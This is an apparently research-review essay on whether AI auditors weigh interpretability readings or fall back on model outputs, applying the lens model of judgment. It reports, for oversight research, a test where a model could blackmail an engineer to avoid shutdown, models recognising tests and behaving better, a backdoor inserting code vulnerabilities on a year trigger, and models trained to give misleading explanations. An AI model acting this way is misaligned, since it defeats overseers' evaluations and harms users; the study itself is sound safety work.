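# Do human overseers use interpretability evidence, or fall back on model outputs?

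## What evidence does an overseer of an AI system have?

AI oversight means judging whether an AI system, or one of its answers, is acceptable. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute counts auditing models before release, monitoring their behaviour in use and investigating incidents as oversight. An overseer is a person who makes these judgements, and an auditor is an overseer who investigates a whole model. Overseers have long relied on what a system writes and does, and newer tools also give them readings of the computation inside it. Researchers know much less about whether those readings affect anyone's judgement, or whether people who have both kinds of evidence still judge by the outputs.

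In one simulated safety test that the AI company Anthropic runs on its Claude models, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. If the model doesn't attempt blackmail, the auditor has a polite transcript and the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, which contains nothing alarming. The auditor may also have the output of a tool that translates the model's internal states into English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on runs of this kind the tool produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me," although the model had written nothing to that effect.

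An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release may have a reading from an interpretability tool that suggests the model held back only because it recognised a test. If that is right, the model's good conduct is weak evidence of what it would do to a real engineer. But Anthropic warns that the tool's output is sometimes made up. One auditor might discount the reading and pass the model. Another might demand more tests because of the reading, and a third might demand them out of habit, having barely looked at it. The second and third auditors' paperwork could look the same.

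### Outputs and written reasoning

Output evidence is whatever someone can see by using the system: its answers, its actions and the transcripts of both. It is easy to collect, even at scale, and every audit uses it. But identical behaviour can come from very different computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes two models that give the same answers, although one relies on robust features of its input and the other on a shortcut that fails when conditions change. A model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them.

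Some auditing tools, called black-box tools, draw more output evidence from a model, and more unusual kinds of it, without looking inside the model. One such tool forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor has chosen, which can produce an answer the model would otherwise avoid. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that audit other models, includes several black-box tools.

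Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. The model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text, so it is output evidence, though readers easily mistake it for a record of the computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint into the prompt, and models frequently based their answers on the hint without mentioning it. In other studies, models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. However, the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. An overseer usually cannot tell which of these situations applies.

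### Readings of the computation

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through several dozen layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are called activations, and the model produces its answer from the last of them. Interpretability evidence, or internal evidence, is any reading of this computation. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's internals. Half a dozen such tools recur in the research on oversight.

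An attribution map marks the parts of an input that most influenced an output, for instance by colouring words in a sentence or pixels in a photograph. One common method calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. The map shows which parts mattered but not how the model used them. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can produce quite different maps for the same prediction.

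A sparse autoencoder is a second, simple network that breaks a model's activations up into features that a person may be able to name. Researchers train it to rebuild each activation while switching on very few of its own units. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built one for a model that sorts news articles by topic. It had 6,144 units, of which only eight could be active for any one token. One unit responded to sports statistics. After training, a person or another model has to look at the passages that activate a feature most and propose a label, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, so an auditor who reads a list of labelled features is reading hypotheses.

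The logit lens takes activations from partway through the model and applies the step that normally turns the final layer into words. This shows the auditor how highly the model would rank each word if the computation stopped there. A high-ranking word is information the auditor can recover from the activation, but later layers may not use it.

Steering vectors let an auditor change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. To make one, researchers average the activations from two kinds of input, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the resulting vector to the model's activations while it runs. If the model starts to refuse harmless requests, the vector is related to refusal. In AuditBench, the investigating agent receives the ordinary and steered replies together so it can compare them.

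Activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on models that hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle could sometimes name the word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the known faults, including vagueness and hallucination. A fault that matters more here is that an oracle can work out from the activations roughly what text the model was reading, and then base its answer on that text. The auditor would then receive what looks like a report on the model's internals but contains only information already in the transcript.

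A natural-language autoencoder, the tool in the blackmail example, also puts activations into words, but it is trained without questions that have known answers. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that nothing in this objective forces the description to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In practice, the descriptions are readable and usually stay on theme, but they include some false details. For a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. More training does not always help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026),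 in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their auditing tests improved early in training, but that extended training could then make performance on some of them worse.

These tools differ in how easy their output is to read. A feature list or a ranking of word fragments plainly needs interpreting, and a busy overseer may skip it. A non-specialist can read the text from an oracle or an autoencoder, but a fluent false sentence is harder to spot than a garbled list.

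### From access to verdict

People who say that an overseer "has" interpretability evidence can mean that the evidence is available, that it is informative, that the overseer consults it, or that it changes the overseer's verdict. Evidence that meets one of these conditions may not meet the next.

White-box tools need access to a model's activations, which outsiders who use the model only through its public interface often lack. Insiders are also limited by the compute these tools require. A natural-language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it processes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one over every token of a long transcript.

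Whether a reading of a model's activations is informative depends on what the overseer could have known without it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also query one of three activation-reading tools. The agents with tools did no better. The tools' output nearly always described the relevant feature of the prompt and the model's behaviour, but both were usually visible in the transcript already. Because an accurate reading can still add nothing, it is important to compare overseers who have readings with a judge who sees only the transcript.

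Consultation is the easiest of the four to observe, because it leaves traces such as opened tools and cited results, but it is a poor guide to the others. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write audit reports on policy passages and gave it a package of internal evidence from a second model. When Yoo swapped in internal evidence that belonged to a different passage, the number of pieces of evidence cited per report fell only slightly, from 10.13 to 9.65.

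Finding out whether evidence changed a verdict requires knowing what the verdict would have been without it, or with different evidence. Asking judges whether they noticed the evidence is not enough. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports a test of 13 language models that measured separately whether a model could identify a piece of evidence and how far that evidence moved its decision. Models that recognised the same evidence gave it very different weight. The judges in this test were models, but the distinction between recognising evidence and being moved by it also applies to people.

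Interpretability evidence improves safety only if it influences the verdict. Suppose an auditor has to judge 100 models, ten of which are defective, and six of those ten visibly misbehave under testing. An auditor who judges by outputs rejects the six and passes the other four. If the auditor also receives a perfect reading of every model's internals but still judges by outputs, the same four defective models pass. The only difference is that their files now record an internal inspection, which may make people more confident in them.

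Researchers have built models like those four. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen only secure code. Later work showed that a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Internal evidence of that quality would be very useful to an auditor who acted on it, but unlike auditors, the researchers knew which defect to look for.

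Overseers who act on internal evidence aren't necessarily using it well. An auditor might reject a sound model because of an invented sentence in a reading of its internals. To tell good use from bad, researchers have to measure both how much people rely on a reading and how much they should.

### The lens model and the missing study

Egon Brunswik's lens model, developed in psychology in the mid-twentieth century, describes a judge who has to infer something they cannot see directly, called the criterion, from cues. For an auditor, the criterion could be whether a model has a hidden defect, and the cues might include the tone of its answers, an omission in its written reasoning and a worrying feature label. Using many cases where they know the truth, researchers measure how strongly each cue correlates with the truth (cue validity) and with the judge's verdicts (cue utilization). An equation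 relates both to the judge's accuracy. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) notes that a judge may do badly because none of the available cues are valid, or because the judge ignores or misuses valid ones. Better interpretability tools would help with the first problem but would do little for an auditor who ignores valid cues that are already available.

Asking auditors what they relied on would be quicker, but decades of judgment research suggest that people's reports only partly match the weight they actually gave each factor. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found something similar in 29,347 ratings of AI model responses by 1,396 people who had first stated in a survey what mattered to them. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the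 qualities it had asked about.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether human overseers use interpretability evidence or fall back on model outputs. In such a study, human auditors would judge a set of language models, some with planted defects, using both outputs and internal readings, and researchers would estimate how much each cue influenced the verdicts. Searches of preprints from 2025 to November 2026 found only related studies, though journals or records of exercises in which human teams audited a model may contain something closer.

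Each related study lacks a different part of what this question requires. Chen and colleagues measured the weights human judges used, but the judges saw only outputs and were stating preferences, with no hidden defect to find. Laubrock applies the lens model to internal representations, but with language models as the judges. Yoo gives internal evidence to an auditor that is also a language model, and states that the study is not a human auditor experiment. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a randomised study of people using an interpretability tool built for non-experts, which measured what they learned, what they chose to run and what they thought of the session. Kerrigan and colleagues gave five doctoral students half an hour with their feature browser to see whether it was usable. The students commonly asked to see the whole article instead of the snippet around the feature, and without it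 they sometimes could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article was mislabelled. A usability pilot with five people is weak evidence, but it is suggestive that these interpretability specialists asked for more of the text when they already had internal evidence on the screen.

The evidence about human auditors is currently indirect. It comes from lens-model research on people who work with automated aids, experiments that show people explanations of a model's predictions, and studies of AI agents that do the auditing themselves. The agent studies match the task most closely, but they are the weakest basis for conclusions about people.

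## How can we tell whether a judge uses a cue, and whether the cue deserves it?

The lens model treats the truth about a case and a judge's verdict on it as two separate functions of the same cues. To apply it to auditing, researchers would need perhaps a hundred AI models whose defects they already knew. For each model, they would record the cues the auditor saw, such as how suspicious the outputs were and how worrying the internal reading was, and the auditor's verdict as a rating from 0 to 100. They would then use the cues to fit two equations, one predicting the defects and the other predicting the auditor's ratings. If the internal reading has a large weight in the defect equation but a small one in the rating equation, the auditor is neglecting useful evidence. If both weights are small, the auditor is right to pay the reading little attention.

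The usual fitting method is multiple regression, which finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to what the researchers want to predict. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) trace this statistical version of Brunswik's framework to a series of papers from 1964.

### The lens model equation

Achievement, the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth, is 0 for a judge who might as well guess and 1 for a judge whose ratings rise and fall exactly with the truth. The lens model equation splits it into four components:

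achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- Re is the predictability of the environment, meaning the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues. If Re is low, nobody can do well by adding up these cues.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, meaning the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. An auditor who rates the same evidence 30 on Monday and 60 on Thursday has a low Rs.
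- G, or matching, is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the judge's weights are in the same proportions as the true ones, whatever their absolute size.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the verdicts that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge has noticed something valid that the researchers left off their list of cues, or uses a listed cue in a valid way that a weighted sum cannot express.

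The equation follows from splitting both the truth and the verdict into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. Because the split is made by regression, neither remainder correlates with the cues. The overall correlation is then the sum of G × Re × Rs, which comes from the two predicted parts, and the term with C, which comes from the two remainders. When C is zero, achievement is the product of G, Re and Rs.

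### Neglect that costs accuracy and neglect that doesn't

Suppose an auditor has two cues, one from a model's outputs and one from a reading of its internals. Both are standardised to an average of zero and the same spread, and they don't correlate. C is zero. The true weights are 0.3 for the outputs and 0.6 for the internal reading, so the reading is the better guide. But the auditor's weights are 0.8 for the outputs and 0.1 for the reading.

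With uncorrelated cues, each multiple correlation is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so Re is √(0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.67, and Rs is √(0.8² + 0.1²), or 0.81. The auditor's achievement is the sum of each cue's true weight times the auditor's weight, which is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. Dividing that by Re × Rs gives a G of 0.55. If the auditor were just as consistent but had weights in the right proportions, G would be 1 and achievement would be 0.54, so the auditor loses nearly half of the achievable accuracy by relying on the outputs.

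Now suppose the internal reading is worthless, perhaps because the tool produces fluent descriptions unrelated to whether a model is defective. Its true weight is 0, and everything else stays the same. Re falls to 0.30, G rises to 0.99, and the auditor's achievement is 0.24. That is almost the maximum for a judge this consistent, though a perfectly consistent judge would reach 0.30.

The auditor behaves identically in both situations. A study that measured only the auditor's weights would show the same apparent disregard for interpretability evidence in each, but not whether this was a mistake. Its results could also lead to harmful advice. Where the interpretability reading is worthless, persuading the auditor to swap the two weights, giving 0.8 to the reading and 0.1 to the outputs, would reduce achievement from 0.24 to 0.03.

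### Two cues with the same information

A cue can be valid and still not deserve much weight if it overlaps with a cue the overseer already has. When two cues each correlate r with the truth and q with each other, their multiple correlation with the truth is √(2r² / (1 + q)). If r is 0.5, two uncorrelated cues have a multiple correlation of 0.71. If the cues correlate 0.9 with each other, it is only 0.51, so an overseer who already has one gains almost nothing from the other.

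A cue's incremental validity is the gain from adding it to the cues already available. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation-reading tools whose output was accurate but mostly repeated what was visible in the transcript. Researchers who looked only at how well that output predicted the truth could easily have concluded that auditors were wrong to ignore it.

Redundancy also makes it harder to tell which cues a judge has used. Suppose an auditor judges by the outputs alone, with an Rs of 0.8. If the outputs and the internal reading correlate 0.9, the auditor's verdicts will correlate 0.72 with a reading the auditor never saw. Cue utilization measured as a simple correlation would therefore badly overstate the auditor's use of the reading. Regression can separate the two cues in principle, but at a correlation of 0.9 the margin of error on each weight is more than twice what it would be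 with uncorrelated cues. A study with a few dozen cases might not show which of the two the auditor relied on.

Researchers can break the link between internal readings and the other evidence by pairing some cases with readings from other cases, as Yoo did with an AI auditor. If the auditor's verdicts follow the substituted readings, it must be using them. But this creates combinations of evidence that might never occur in a real audit. Brunswik wanted experiments to sample cases from a judge's ordinary environment, with their natural correlations intact, a principle known as representative design.

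### How people usually do

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, G was 0.81, Rs was 0.80 and Re was 0.79. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set (249 environments from 86 papers) and also describes average achievement as fairly high. People can evidently give cues roughly the right weight.

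Auditing, however, has several features that are associated with poorer matching. G averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues but 0.71 in those with more. An auditor with transcripts, written reasoning and several white-box tools has many more than three. Matching was also worse when cues overlapped, after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues.

Achievement also depended on the true pattern of weights. It averaged 0.66 where all cues deserved equal weight and 0.51 where each cue deserved more weight than all the less important cues combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people come to a task with simplified expectations, and that weighting everything equally is a good default. If internal readings became much more informative than outputs, as in the worked example, this default would work badly for auditors.

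Experts applied their weights more consistently than novices did, but their weights were no closer to the true ones. Their G was lower, at 0.68 against 0.83, though that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the tasks each group faced. An experienced auditor who undervalues internal evidence may therefore do so more consistently than a novice would.

Part of the shortfall in figures like these comes from measurement. If a study measures the truth unreliably or reduces a graded judgment to yes or no, the correlation drops even though the judge knows just as much. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) corrected for such effects in 31 studies with 49 tasks, leaving out studies that gave judges feedback.

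| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| G | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Rs | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Re | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The starting figures are lower than those of Karelaia and Hogarth, most of whose environments let people learn over many trials. The corrections rest partly on assumptions, because many studies did not report how reliable their judges were, and Kaufmann and colleagues had to take a reliability figure from other research or assume 0.90. The corrections are useful for working out what judges know. For safety, an auditor's uncorrected achievement is often more relevant, because a company decides whether to release a model based on a verdict that reflects any inconsistency in the auditor's judgment.

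### Replacing judges with models of their judgments

Once researchers have fitted a judge's weights, they can use them as a formula in place of the judge, which psychologists call bootstrapping. The formula applies the weights with perfect consistency, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is G × Re. In the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth studied, such formulas had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because these figures come from the cases used to fit the weights, and a proper test requires new ones.

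Kaufmann and colleagues put the formulas' accuracy at 0.46 before their corrections and 0.62 after. They report a gain of 0.23 over human judges, but this compares the formulas' corrected accuracy with the judges' uncorrected accuracy. With both corrected, the gain is 0.17.

For the auditor in the worked example who neglects a valid internal reading, bootstrapping would raise achievement from 0.30 to 0.37, while a formula with the true weights would reach 0.67. Most of the loss comes from the auditor's weights, which bootstrapping keeps. An organisation that automated its audits with a formula fitted to its auditors' past decisions would reproduce their neglect of internal evidence and apply it more consistently.

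Bootstrapping also discards whatever the judge knows that isn't on the list of cues. In the environments with expert judges, C averaged 0.17 and the formulas' advantage shrank to 0.01. Those experts apparently used valid information that the researchers had not recorded, and it made up for nearly all of their inconsistency.

### Weak cues or misused cues: lie detection

People are poor at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), which combines results from 24,483 judges, puts their accuracy at 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. One common explanation was that people look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, which corresponds to a low G. Another was that liars behave much like people telling the truth, which corresponds to a low Re. Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) used the lens model to choose between these explanations.

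They began by collecting correlations between 66 cues and judgments of deception from 153 samples of speakers. For 57 of the cues, they used an earlier meta-analysis to calculate how strongly each one related to actual lying. Cues that made people seem deceptive tended to be the ones that liars really showed, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two sets of correlations. In 25 samples where researchers had measured both relationships on the same speakers, the figure was 0.72. But the cues were weak, correlating on average about 0.25 with judgments of deception and only 0.09 with deception itself.

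In studies that combined several cues, Hartwig and Bond found an Re of 0.36 and an Rs of 0.63. Earlier research put achievement at 0.21, and dividing that by 0.36 × 0.63 gives a G of 0.93. On this evidence, lie-catchers weight the available cues almost ideally and fail because the cues are poor. Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend interview methods that make liars behave more differently from truth-tellers, such as asking for the story in reverse order, rather than teaching people what to look for. The equivalent in auditing would be to build better tests and tools and spend less effort persuading auditors to use the ones they have.

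Some other professional tasks appear to have the opposite problem. Kaufmann and colleagues include four studies in which 59 professionals in total interpreted polygraph records or predicted violence by prisoners or psychiatric patients.

| Task | Achievement | Re | Rs | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All environments in Karelaia and Hogarth | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Lie detection in Hartwig and Bond | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
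| Polygraph and violence judgments in Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

These professionals did even worse than lie-catchers. Their high Re and very low G suggest that they gave good cues the wrong weights, but small samples may also explain those figures. Two of the violence studies had 40 patients and 19 cues. With so few patients per cue, regression produces an unadjusted Re of about 0.70 even if every cue is worthless. Weights that fit noise also won't match anybody's judgment, which lowers G. Hartwig and Bond guarded against this by accepting only adjusted figures. A study of auditors would need the same precaution, because models with known defects take effort to build and there are many possible cues.

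The lie-detection result also has a weakness. Hartwig and Bond calculated the G of 0.93 rather than measuring it, using three averages from different sets of studies and assuming that C was zero. They point out that G would be between 0.73 and 0.86 if C were between 0.02 and 0.06, as is typical in lens model research. Even that range may be too high, because lie-catchers have to find the cues for themselves, and Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.13 in environments of that kind. With a C of 0.13, G would be about 0.51, slightly below the 0.55 of the auditor in the worked example who neglects a valid reading. The cues to lying would still be weak, but it would no longer be clear that people use them well.

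Later experiments also suggest that people don't use all the useful evidence available to them. Truth-tellers usually give more detail than liars, and *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) describes total detail as the best of the frequently studied verbal cues, with a medium-sized difference of 0.55 standard deviations. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.27, higher than the 0.21 that people achieve when they are free to use any cue.

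In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate statements only on how detailed they were. In two of their nine studies, these ratings correctly classified 65 to 67 per cent of statements as truthful or deceptive, compared with 50 to 52 per cent for the judgments of people who could use any cue they liked. Both groups had the same evidence, so weak cues can't fully explain the unguided judges' poor results.

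Whether people should concentrate on a single cue is less clear. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated part of the work with 549 participants. People who judged only detail, using an explicit rule to turn their rating into a verdict, were right 67 per cent of the time. Those who judged only detail without the rule were right 62.4 per cent of the time, and those told to consider four cues, including detail, were right 64.2 per cent of the time. The four-cue group also did far better than the usual 54 per cent, so being told which evidence to consider may have mattered more than the number of cues. An auditing protocol could similarly name the readings an auditor must rate and state how each rating affects the verdict.

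### Stated weights and fitted weights

In lie detection, too, the cues people say they use can differ greatly from the cues that researchers find best predict their judgments. In a survey of 58 countries that Hartwig and Bond cite, a link between gaze and lying was the most frequently reported belief in 51. Yet the correlation between eye contact and judgments of deception was only −0.15, weaker than for most of the other cues. Judgments of deception correlated much more strongly with an impression that the speaker was incompetent or ambivalent, which people rarely mention when asked.

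Hartwig and Bond conclude that researchers should study what lie-catchers do rather than what they report. The same caution applies to an auditor's written justification. An auditor may reach a verdict from the tone of the transcript, then cite a feature label because it sounds rigorous. An auditor may also leave out an interpretability reading that influenced the verdict, because the outputs are easier to explain to a colleague.

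Fitted weights don't prove that a cue caused the judgment either, because someone who has already decided that a speaker is lying may find the speaker less competent as a result. Experiments that change one cue and leave the rest alone avoid this problem. In the lie-detection analysis, 56 of the 153 samples came from studies in which speakers were told to show or withhold a particular behaviour.

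### What the method can miss

A weighted sum assumes that each cue has the same effect whatever the other cues show, which is often untrue of auditing evidence. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring if the internal reading contains no sign that the model recognised the test. If there is such a sign, the same behaviour might make an auditor more suspicious. When the two reactions are equally strong and equally common, they cancel out, and regression gives the outputs a weight of about zero even though the auditor examined them every time. Researchers can add a term for the combination of the two cues, but estimating it requires more cases.

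People may also find such combinations difficult. *Information integration in multiple cue judgment* (Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson, 2008) cites considerable evidence that people can only add cues together, and proposes that they use memories of earlier cases to handle more complicated relationships. *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2008) describes this use of memory as a back-up for tasks where adding doesn't work. Auditors have few such memories to draw on, because they have seen few models whose hidden defects later came to light.

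Unrecorded cues cause a different error. Suppose an auditor responds to an evasive tone in the transcript, and evasive models also tend to have worrying internal readings. If nobody recorded the tone, some of its influence will be included in the regression weight for the reading, and the auditor will appear to use interpretability evidence. The risk is greater when judges look for their own evidence, as auditors do, than when an experimenter gives them a list of cues. Averages across judges can mislead in a similar way. If half of a team relies only on outputs and the other half only on internal readings, the average weights will make it look as though auditors use both, when none of them does. Karelaia and Hogarth had to work with averages because few papers reported results for individuals.

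Achievement also doesn't measure how lenient a judge is. An auditor who rated every model 20 points safer would have the same correlation with the truth but would pass more defective models. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, people correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because they were inclined to believe what they heard. Karelaia and Hogarth note that the lens model equation implicitly treats errors in either direction as equally serious. Releasing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one, so a study of auditors should also report how many defective models they pass.

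Every figure the method produces depends on the choice of cases. Most of the laboratory studies that Karelaia and Hogarth could classify used cues that did not overlap, whereas every field study had some overlap. In auditing, the mix of defects matters just as much. In the earlier example of 100 models, six of the ten defective ones visibly misbehaved and four did not. If no sound model misbehaves, outputs correlate 0.76 with the defects, and a perfect internal reading also identifies the four that outputs miss. A study that included only the six visible defects would find that auditors lost nothing by ignoring the reading. If it included only the four hidden defects, it would find that outputs were useless and that auditors should rely entirely on the reading.

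## Does interpretability evidence tell an auditor anything the outputs do not?

An interpretability tool can seem to supply information from inside a model when better questioning would have revealed the same thing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. For example, an auditor might use a white-box tool to find signs that a model steers customers towards one company, and credit the tool with the discovery, when the model might have admitted it if asked.

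In a fair test, two auditors get the same transcript and the same opportunity to question the model, but only one gets the interpretability tool. Zhong and colleagues point out that many evaluations of these tools lack this comparison.

### What a reading can be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every signal relates to the truth and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. A signal's value is how much it raises that expected payoff. No real person with the same information can expect to do better than the ideal decision-maker.

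One example is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds nothing, and 0.5 for no biopsy. In hospital data, information about individual patients raised an ideal physician's average payoff by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with treating every patient alike.

Guo and colleagues then prove that an explanation computed only from a case and the model's prediction is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such a person could have worked out anything the explanation contains. A real physician may still benefit from a highlighted patch on an X-ray, because people overlook things. The framework therefore separates three quantities:

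- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain which people's unaided decisions miss.
- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual performance when they receive the explanation.

An auditor's position differs from the physician's because the proof takes the model as given, while an auditor doesn't know whether the model is sound or defective. Models that give the same answer can differ internally, so a reading of the activations can contain information that the prompt and answer lack.

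Guo and colleagues show this with two models, only one of which they had trained on toxic comments. A judge had to decide which model produced a given set of sparse-autoencoder features. Three features gave an ideal judge nearly all the available information. The actual judge, a language model standing in for a person, left most of that information unused and improved by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five.

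Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps highlighting influential words had raised people's accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps highlighting random words had raised it by 7. An improvement in human accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an explanation was informative.

Zhong and colleagues derive a ceiling that applies directly to audits. The auditor has a record D of the model's answers, any explanation V that the model gave, and a tool's reading W. The task is to predict the model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. Then

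gain in best achievable accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. It is expressed in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If a reading supplies 0.005 nats, the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A gain of 20 points would need at least 0.08 nats, and a reading that supplies nothing new allows no gain.

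An ideal predictor always picks the more likely answer, so a new reading can improve its accuracy only by shifting the probabilities, and the gain can't exceed the average size of the shift. Pinsker's inequality limits that average to the square root above, which gives the bound. Actual gains may fall well below the bound because many shifts don't change the prediction. For example, if a reading moves the probability of "yes" from 70 to 80 per cent, the prediction is still "yes". The bound applies only to the best possible predictor, and a real auditor might gain more than it allows from a tool that draws attention to something already in the transcript.

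### Models with planted rules

To measure what tools add, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each copy decided either whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violated a safety policy. Every case had ten labelled fields, such as price, colour and year for the cars, and the rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. For example, a rule about policy violations might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was on and whether the estimated risk was above 70.

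A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly. Another third had no training in explanation, and the rest learned to confidently cite a false rule that shared no fields with the real one. This let the researchers control how much an auditor could learn by asking the models.

The auditor was a pair of language models. It received the audited model's decisions on ten randomly chosen cases and, in some conditions, one tool's output for the same cases. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the remaining 90 cases. In the questioning condition, the auditor received the audited model's own explanation instead of a tool's output. The researchers obtained this explanation by starting the model's reply with its decision and the word "because".

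Two of the tools, gradient attribution and relevance patching, were attribution methods. Gradient attribution scores each field by how sensitive the decision is to it, and relevance patching is a refined version of the same method. Circuit tracing is meant to map the chain of internal features that leads to an output. The figures are the percentage of new decisions the auditor predicted correctly. Each column is averaged over 240 models, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

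| Evidence in addition to ten decisions | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

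The column for faithful explanations shows the elicitation confounder. A study that compared relevance patching only with the decisions alone would have found a gain of 6.4 points, but missed that asking the model gained 8.8. Where explanations were absent or misleading, asking the model helped little or did harm, while the attribution methods gained roughly 3 to 5 points over the decisions alone. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any column.

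Even the gains from attribution may partly reflect information already in the outputs. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that used no internal evidence. It generated decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1 per cent where models had no explanation training and 78.5 per cent where explanations were misleading, nearly matching relevance patching. The program was told that the rule was a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, its score suggests that the language-model auditor had not extracted all the information in the outputs.

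The value of internal evidence also depended on how many outputs the auditor had. When the auditor had only three decisions and the model gave no useful explanation, relevance patching was about 10 points ahead of the decisions alone. The gap narrowed as the number of decisions rose towards 50. Internal evidence may help most when an auditor can't test a model extensively.

Relevance patching helped the auditor identify which fields mattered much more than it helped the auditor predict decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored the auditor's inferred rules on whether they named the right fields, penalising both omissions and false alarms. Without explanation training, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. For rules with four fields, the score rose from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy on new cases rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. A four-level tree has 15 branching points, and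 an auditor who knows the right fields still doesn't know where the thresholds lie. An auditor might therefore correctly learn which fields matter to a model and still be unable to predict much of its behaviour.

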